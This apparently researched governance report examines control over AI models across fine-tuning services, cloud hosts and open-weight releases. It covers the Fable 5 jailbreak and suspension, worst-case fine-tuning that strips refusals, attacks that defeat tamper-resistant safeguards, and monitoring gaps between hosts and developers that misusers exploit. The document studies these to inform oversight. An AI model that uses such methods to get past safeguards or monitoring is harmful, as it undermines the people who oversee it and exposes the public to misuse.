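Other customers could train these models at Microsoft only until the base models' scheduled retirement there in October 2026. Microsoft has already extended the dates once. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in February 2026 that hundreds of customers used tuned versions of the two models and that service would end on 31 March 2027. By June, Microsoft had moved that date back by six months. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run at Microsoft for nine months after OpenAI retires the model. During that time Microsoft,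 not OpenAI, runs the documented tests on any new variant.

OpenAI's withdrawal hasn't ended closed fine-tuning. Sawers also reports that in May 2026 businesses could still tune Google's Gemini models through its cloud service Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock.

Its effect on control depends on what OpenAI's customers do next. Those who return to written instructions use a model whose weights OpenAI has tested and can update for everyone, but those who still need training may choose an open-weight model and train it where OpenAI's screening and tests don't apply.

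### Services that let customers take the weights away

A customer can also pay for training and keep the tuned model. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, introduced such a service in October 2025 in *Announcing Tinker*. The customer writes the training program, and the company runs it on its own processors to tune an open-weight model. The customer can download the tuned weights and run them on its own computers or with another host.

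Tinker uses LoRA, so the customer downloads only the additional weights and combines them with the base model, which anyone can get. Microsoft also uses LoRA for the models it tunes, but the additional weights from a tuned GPT-4.1 would be of little use outside the service, because they work only with GPT-4.1's weights, which are not public.

Until a customer downloads the trained weights, Thinking Machines has some of the same powers as OpenAI. It can refuse the customer, stop a job, or test a model before releasing it. The power to refuse is weak, because a customer it turns away can download the same base model and train it on rented processors.

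## When a cloud partner runs a closed model: who watches, who decides and who can stop it

Many businesses buy access to closed models from the cloud company that already stores their data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other companies' models through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry, which is part of its Azure cloud, and Google through Google Cloud. The cloud company runs the model in some of these arrangements and the developer runs it in others, though the customer's experience is much the same. Whoever runs the model gets most of the control that a developer has over a model it serves itself.

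### Who runs the model

AWS runs the models on Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the developer delivers a model and AWS copies it into a separate account, one for each developer in each region. The Bedrock team owns these accounts and the developer can't enter them, so the developer can't read the logs, customers' requests or the model's answers. It presumably can't patch or switch off that copy without AWS's help either.

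OpenAI's models on Azure work in a similar way. Microsoft hosts them, keeps them separate from OpenAI's own services, and doesn't give OpenAI the customers' requests, answers or training data.

Microsoft also sells Claude through Foundry, but Anthropic runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, all the models are available on Anthropic's own machines and some are also available on Azure's, and Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles customers' data.

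When AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5, it offered the model on Bedrock and also on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. The service a customer chooses therefore determines which company watches its requests.

Google Cloud seems closer to Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance that the model runs in the customer's part of the cloud on both services. That doesn't show who reviews suspected misuse there. The table compares the other arrangements.

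| | Claude on Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude on Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model and holds the weights | AWS, in accounts that Anthropic can't enter | Microsoft | Anthropic, on its own machines or, for some models on Foundry, on Azure's |
| Who can read requests | AWS, for models whose developer requires human review | Authorised Microsoft staff, after its systems flag a problem | Anthropic |
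| Who monitors for misuse | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Whether customers can have monitoring reduced | AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, but eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026 | Approved customers can end storage and human review, though automated checks may continue | Claude Platform on AWS offers zero data retention on request, with stricter rules for some models |
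| Who can suspend a customer | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic; the cloud company also controls the customer's cloud account |
| Who withdraws the model | AWS, which Anthropic can ask to do so | Microsoft, on its own schedule | Anthropic; Foundry follows its retirement schedule |

### The dispute over who reviews Fable 5's traffic

At the start of June 2026, AWS monitored Bedrock without any human review. According to the version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* then in force, classifiers sorted requests and answers by type of harm, and AWS looked for repeated problems in the results. AWS might share the classifiers' scores with a developer such as Anthropic, but never the text, so the developer could learn at most that something looked wrong.

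Anthropic asked for much more when it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic required all requests and answers to be stored for 30 days, and it also required human review. AWS explained at the launch that some patterns of misuse don't show in a single exchange. It also warned customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary.

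Many customers had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed inside that boundary. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who argued that Bedrock had lost its value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. One customer with health data already had the agreement with AWS that it legally needed to share such data, and asked whether Anthropic would offer one too. Customers' security teams had a more immediate problem, because the setting that allowed data sharing became available at the same time as the model, without advance notice, and AWS recorded changes to it in a log that their existing Bedrock alarms didn't cover.

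Microsoft objected too. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic applied the 30-day rule on every platform and could keep content for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as a violation.

AWS has since taken over the review. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS shares no content with developers and that its own staff carry out the human review Anthropic requires for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The newer version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS runs automated checks on all stored traffic and that its staff may read what the classifiers flag.

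In STAMP's terms, Anthropic can still require someone to collect the feedback but no longer receives it. The compromise protects customers' confidentiality, and a person may now read suspicious traffic on Bedrock, which nobody did before June. But the compromise also makes an investigation like the chikungunya case harder. Anthropic traced those requests by linking accounts and examining stored conversations. If a group divided its work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, AWS and Anthropic would each see only part of it.

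Some customers are exempt even from AWS's review. AWS and Anthropic built a programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS's 30-day rule will apply to them too, though the plan is to let them keep the data in their own storage, under their own encryption keys. AWS decides on exemptions account by account, in coordination with the developer, so Anthropic has some say in which customers go unreviewed.

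Bedrock's rules also vary by developer. For most of OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, and checks it automatically. A pattern that appears only across several requests is therefore easier to find in Fable's traffic than in traffic from OpenAI's models, although AWS monitors both.

### What can go wrong with two controllers

Most hazards in these arrangements come from gaps between the two companies, and can arise even if each does its own job well. For example, each may assume that the other is watching for abuse. Azure customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft stops storing their requests for human review. Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. OpenAI can't make up for this, because it doesn't receive the requests. If OpenAI judged a model's risk on the assumption that Microsoft's staff could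 review suspicious use, that assumption would be wrong for every customer with an exemption.

One company may also never learn of misuse that the other notices. When AWS suspects a violation on Bedrock, it may ask the customer by email for an explanation, and may suspend one who doesn't answer or breaks the rules. Its public documentation doesn't describe notifying the model's developer. The contracts between the companies may require this, and developers sometimes warn each other, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case. But unless the companies regularly share this information, AWS could suspend a customer for trying to build a weapon with Claude while Anthropic continued to serve the same people directly.

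The companies also enforce different policies. AWS says each developer on Bedrock has its own acceptable use policy, which applies alongside AWS's rules for the platform. AWS therefore has to interpret policies that other companies wrote, and the hard cases are often legitimate work that looks like misuse. AWS gives the examples of police analysts who read threats and healthcare workers who process notes on people in crisis. If AWS and Anthropic judge such work differently, a customer can be blocked on one service and accepted on the other, and people who intend misuse will prefer the more lenient service.

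A suspended customer can try to return through another company. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* points out that customers can run their work on several platforms and switch when one fails. That also helps a customer whom one platform has suspended. Signing up for Claude Platform on AWS creates a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any the customer already has. Anthropic asks for the organisation's name, type, country and intended use, and could compare these with its list of banned customers. On Bedrock, AWS holds the customer's account details, so AWS would have to make the comparison.

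The last of these hazards has the clearest evidence. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the platform's researchers continued to access Claude through partners that did not store conversations. The other hazards follow from how the companies have divided the work, and such a failure might be hard to see from outside because neither company would have the whole record.

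### How the Fable 5 suspension reached the cloud platforms

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after it became available. The episode began with Amazon, one of the model's hosts. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic as well as a seller of its models.

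On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The models stayed up, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios reports that the White House sent the order, while IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* names the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

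The order used export controls, the rules that restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Americans could legally have kept using them, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls for checking users' nationality.

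By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. The government had ordered Anthropic to act, but Anthropic could close only its own service and had to ask AWS to close the copy on Bedrock. InfoQ reports that AWS updated its launch announcement that day to say that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users. The shutdown took hours rather than weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept running. It depended on AWS's cooperation, though. If AWS had refused, Anthropic could have complained that AWS was breaking their contract, but it had no access to the accounts where the model was running.

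Whether the shutdown was justified depends largely on what Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic says they found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

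Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests, but the tests were specific, and it named the models that others could use to check them. Its case is stronger on the narrow question of whether the technique gave attackers something new. But the government's complaint was partly about how seriously a developer should take a warning before it knows how bad the problem is.

To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for some US organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that the Commerce Department made that decision.

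Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. On Bedrock it came back in stages. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, confirms that the model was running there on 1 July. But one of Bedrock's two technical interfaces still returned an error in every region that Classmethod checked. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model had appeared on that interface by 5 July. The delay did little harm because the model was safe enough to sell again, but a similar delay in withdrawing a dangerous model would mean that the control action came too late.

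One cause of the confusion was that the companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) is. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it requires, and how easily others could discover it. A technique that produces only what weaker models already offer would score low on the first measure. Agreed scores would give hosts and developers a common basis for deciding how urgent a problem is, but wouldn't oblige a host to warn the developer before calling the government.

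### What a contract can restore, and where it is all that remains

A developer can use its contract with a cloud company to recover some of the control it gives up. Anthropic now classes its strongest models as Covered Models, which carry additional rules on data storage, safety review and access wherever they are sold (AWS, 2026). Bedrock enforces some of these rules in software. A customer who hasn't agreed to AWS's human review gets an error when it tries to use Fable, unless it has an exemption, so it can't ignore the rule as it could a sentence in the terms of use. But Anthropic can't read the traffic, so it has to trust AWS to do the review properly and pass on what matters.

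Government customers often need the arrangement in which Anthropic can see the least. Anthropic directs organisations to Bedrock if they need certain US government security approvals, including those for sensitive defence data, because AWS operates the whole service. Classified networks can be even more isolated. If a network is air-gapped, it has no connection to outside systems, so the developer can't reach a model there over the internet.

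The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was partly about what this isolation means. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Negotiations broke down in February 2026. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a threat to its systems, and Anthropic sued in March.

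In court, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if it believed the department was crossing the company's limits. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a sworn declaration that the company could not do this. Once a contractor was running Claude on an air-gapped government system, he said, Anthropic could not log in, shut the model down or see what users typed. It could supply an update, but the department would have to approve and install it.

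These positions conflict less than they seem to. Ramasamy described the copy the department already had, and an air gap makes his account plausible. The government's argument is stronger for later versions, because Anthropic trains them and could make them refuse more military tasks. Even then, the department could test an update before adopting it and keep the old version if it didn't like the new one. It would lose the improvements but still have a working model.

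The same isolation makes Anthropic's limits on use harder to enforce. Claude's training might lead it to refuse some forbidden tasks, but Anthropic couldn't see whether it had refused, block the user or withdraw the model. Anthropic could sue for breach of contract or decline to supply the next version, but only after someone with access to the network told it about the breach.

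## The last decisions before the weights are published: staged release, worst-case testing and built-in safeguards

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model, delay its release or keep it in-house. Afterwards, it cannot roll back a bad version the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer therefore has to anticipate, before publishing, every problem that the developer of a closed model could deal with later.

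The developer also has to judge what others could make from its model. Tse and colleagues would assess a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning. In STAMP's terms, the developer's process model has to include derivatives that nobody has made yet. The developer can learn something about them by releasing the model in stages and by running its own attacks on it. It can also try to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

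### Eleven days as a service: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai followed a similar schedule in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

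Accounts differ slightly on the order in which Z.ai gave access to GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated the model first and that broader access followed. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, customers could use it through Z.ai's coding products and API from the launch on 14 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for the partners. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. If that is right, both models were available only as services for eleven days.

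Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify a delay of this kind on safety grounds. This suggests that Moonshot did not give that reason for its eleven-day delay in July, though it had much the same opportunity to do so.

During such an interval, the developer can see how people use the model and can still change the weights before publishing them. Casper and colleagues say the purpose of staged deployment is to let the developer look for unexpected uses, then adjust its safeguards or release plan. For example, if a partner finds an easy way past the model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or postpone the release.

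Other people can also use the time to prepare. Z.ai says its security work with Chinese teams found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and that it had made only 53 of the vulnerabilities public by the launch. Each flaw a project fixes before the weights come out leaves users of the downloaded model with one fewer to exploit, and the fix lasts after the developer has lost control of the model. But eleven days is very little time to fix more than two thousand flaws, and users of the software then need time to install the fixes. In a later Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 took advantage of that delay by turning published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

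The developer learns much less about deliberate misuse from the interval. Z.ai had announced roughly when the weights would arrive, so anyone planning misuse could wait two weeks and avoid being monitored. Traffic on the service also shows only how the model behaves as Z.ai runs it. To learn what fine-tuning could do to the model, Z.ai would have had to fine-tune it or give the weights to partners who would.

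Publishing the weights also made the restrictions on the service much less important. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. By early September, the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face had no approval step and showed 442,064 downloads. Fewer people than that probably downloaded the model, since many will have fetched the files more than once.

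How much the delay achieved depends on what Z.ai learned and whether it would have changed its plans in response. The company announced the length of the delay before testing was complete. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present the release as an example of publishing weights only after safety evaluations, but don't report what the partners found or what Z.ai changed. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* points out that the published cyber results come from Z.ai's own evaluation, not an independent certification. The release is good evidence that a company can delay publishing its weights and still compete, but weaker evidence that the delay made the model safer.

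### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that those figures describe the model as released, while a determined attacker will use a modified one.

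OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI simulated the attack using its own internal training methods. It first made a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its scores on general tests. It then trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, on 264 hacking challenges.

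They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for High capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

The training made a clear difference in biology. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this. But the tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It generally outscored the other open-weight models, but often only slightly. In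 outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Removing the original model's refusals didn't help because it had never refused the cyber tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging time and giving up on promising approaches.

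OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, but few developers appear to have done it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers had done this testing thoroughly. Tse and colleagues now consider it necessary before any open-weight release, and note that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

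But the study could find only the capabilities that OpenAI's methods brought out in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and gave the model simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have brought out more. A year later, Z.ai got far more out of further training. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from training after the base model was built. My Big Plunge reports that its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

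Z.ai reported these figures itself, and few outsiders could match its training. But GLM-5.2 was already open-weight, and an assessment of it as released would have greatly underestimated what Z.ai could make from the same base two months later.

The result also depends on what attacker the developer assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this assumption vague, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. OpenAI specified several of these, so readers can see whom its test leaves out, most obviously a state programme with more money and time.

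### Small increases that add up

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to High capability, and whether the model would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. The second question concerns what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, meaning how far a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies.

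On the second question, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without a browser. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had not given the other models the same training or tools.

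It is reasonable to measure marginal risk, because if anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and denies its benefits to researchers and small companies. But the result depends on which model is used for comparison. A closed model with the same skills as an open-weight one is less useful to an attacker if its filters and account bans work. OpenAI compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what attackers might get from o3 by evading its safeguards. That is a fair upper limit, but it does not account for any protection the safeguards provide.

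A series of releases can also become dangerous even if each one passes the test. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some measure of danger, experts consider 60 unacceptable, and each new model scores three points more than the last. Each release adds little, but the seventh scores 61. The test does not measure the total increase because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

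Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and adjust their thresholds. Both suggestions are sensible, but a developer that stops at 58 can't prevent a competitor from releasing a model that scores 61, and no one above the developers is responsible for the cumulative increase.

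### Safeguards added after training

A developer that expects people to tamper with its model can try to make tampering harder. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone who has the model's weights to remove a safeguard. Researchers often measure it in training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) claimed the first method that withstood rigorous attack. It applied the method to dangerous knowledge and to the refusal of harmful requests, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others questioned how durable such safeguards were. According to Tse and colleagues, they found that common tests can make the safeguards look more durable than they are. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien,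 Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi's group and another team found that the 2024 method struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated skills. It adds that existing safeguards of this kind generally fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

This is probably because such training hides knowledge more than it removes it. The model learned the dangerous facts early, from an enormous amount of text. A short period of later training mostly changes whether it uses them, and more training can reverse that change.

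The newest results are worse for these defences. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) observed that designers had assumed an attacker would need to fine-tune the model. When the researchers tried simpler, well-known techniques that involve no fine-tuning, the share of successful attacks on protected models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case, so a defence that is hard to remove by fine-tuning can still be easy to bypass.

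### Knowledge that the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. Most documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. In the fuller version, a small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove. The process used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data, including much that was harmless.

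The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but far worse on questions about the removed subject, scoring no better than chance in one format. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtering still held up more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other safeguards but did not weaken the filtering.

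In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. The harmless substitute data they used, together with its tests, cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Getting the data is a plausible obstacle for an individual or a small group, but less so for a state laboratory that already has it.

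The experiment used small models and tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons, so the results don't establish how filtering would affect a large model that can plan experiments and use tools.

Users can also supply the information the filter removed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages on its own. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the dangerous subject, helped against supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They point out that when information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the model adds less. But the model may still save the person the work of understanding it.

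OpenAI had less success with filtering in gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Once they had removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

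The two results may be compatible. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject, while OpenAI left in about half of several relevant datasets. A large model may learn enough from that half. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may depend on how a developer does it. They also note that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes comparisons difficult.

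Filtering is less promising for cybersecurity. A developer can remove much of virology from the training data and still have a useful programming assistant, but a model that can find flaws to repair them can also be used to find flaws to attack. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Z.ai says in its model card that cyber capability developed faster than it expected as it scaled up later training. Most of the gains it advertises from that training are in coding and long tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, so the gain was at least partly intended. In either case, the skill came largely from practice on tasks, which a filter on the original training text would not have removed.

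Tse and colleagues describe a newer idea that might help, in which a developer trains selected capabilities into separate modules and leaves those modules out of the published weights. Researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale. For now, filtering seems the best safeguard for specialised scientific knowledge, while a developer worried about cyberattacks has to rely more on deciding whether to publish at all.

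### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework turns that decision into three categories.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others strip of safeguards or train to do harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms reduce it | Release in stages, limit access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offer only a service while evaluating the weights |
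| Red | The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, for example in biological threats or cyber offence | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

An open-weight model should enter a stricter zone at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues give two main reasons. The provider of a closed model can reduce some risk with filters and bans, but it loses those controls if it publishes the weights. Publication also makes the model available to everyone at once, from casual users to professional teams. One skilled team can then remove the safeguards and share the modified model, which people without that skill can download.

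The threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. A country can tolerate a more capable model if software projects fix flaws quickly and companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Open weights can help with this defence, because defenders can run and adapt them too. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable the next.

This framework is sound, but it leaves much to judgement. It recommends weighing the model's skills, the likely attackers, the setting and society's defences together, without a separate test for each, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and context. But Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show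 that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer can therefore be much more confident about putting a model in the red zone than in the green one.

GLM-5.3's early stages fit the yellow zone well, since Z.ai restricted some features and offered a service while it evaluated the model. But the last stage was an open download, which the framework's logic allows only once a model's risk has become broadly acceptable. Before then, the developer has to find that the risk is smaller than it feared, improve safeguards that survive publication, or give defenders enough time to fix what the model could attack. A delay that ends on a fixed date doesn't guarantee any of these.

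The framework also considers a model that is found to belong in the red zone only after its weights are public. The developer can't suspend that release, so the response has to come from the hubs, hosts and other organisations around the model.

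## Licences and terms of use as control after release

A developer that publishes weights can still attach a licence to them. The licence may forbid certain uses or require large companies to negotiate, and a user who breaks it risks losing the right to use the model and being sued. In STAMP's terms, the licence is a control action, but a much weaker one than banning an account, because the downloaded model works as well after a breach as before. The threat matters only if the developer learns of the breach, can identify who is responsible, and can persuade a court to act.

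### From MIT to Kimi K3

Many developers release their models under the MIT licence or Apache 2.0, both written for software. Both let anyone copy, change, share and sell the material, provided that the copyright notices stay with it (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). The Open Source Initiative has approved both, and its definition of open source rules out limits on the field of use (Dolan, *For Approval*, 2026). A developer that chooses either licence therefore has no legal grounds to object to a harmful use unless the use is illegal for some other reason.

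Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires everyone who uses the model to agree to Meta's acceptable use policy. It sets additional commercial terms for companies above a certain number of monthly users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has no use policy, but it requires most companies that want to sell access to the model to negotiate with Moonshot first.

| Licence | Conditions for everyone | Limits on use | Extra conditions for large companies |
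|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices; a user who sues over patents in the material loses the patent licence | None | None |
| Llama 3.2 | Obey the law and pass on an attribution notice with every copy | Meta's acceptable use policy | Commercial terms for companies over the user threshold on the version's release date |
| Kimi K3 | Keep the notice and obey the law | None beyond the law | An agreement with Moonshot for companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in yearly revenue; very large products must display the name "Kimi K3" |

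Some developers have dropped their restrictions. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* notes that DeepSeek's early models had a custom licence that limited use, while its more recent ones use MIT. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Moonshot instead added restrictions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalls that Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 with a lightly modified MIT licence, which only required very large products to display the model's name.

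### What Moonshot gains over hosts

The new condition applies to companies that Moonshot can easily find. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page defines "model as a service" as giving others access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. A company that runs such a business and whose group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months needs a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The condition doesn't cover products that use the model only for specific features, or services that only pass requests to someone else's host.

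In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Hosts also have to advertise, so Moonshot can see who is selling its model. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Moonshot can check each provider against its list of agreements.

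An agreement can give Moonshot money and perhaps some information about how customers use its model. In August 2026, Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that the company wanted up to 30% of what the three cloud companies earned from K3. Those talks were at an early stage, but some smaller platforms had already signed. The unresolved issues included access to data and how to audit customers' token use. Moonshot would at least learn from an audit how heavily customers use the model. If the data under discussion includes customers' requests, Moonshot could also learn what they use the model for.

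Hosts can also impose terms that the public licence lacks. Databricks, a data company that sells access to Kimi models, bars its customers from using them to build a competing model and may suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of doing so. The K3 licence does not ban people who download the weights from doing this.

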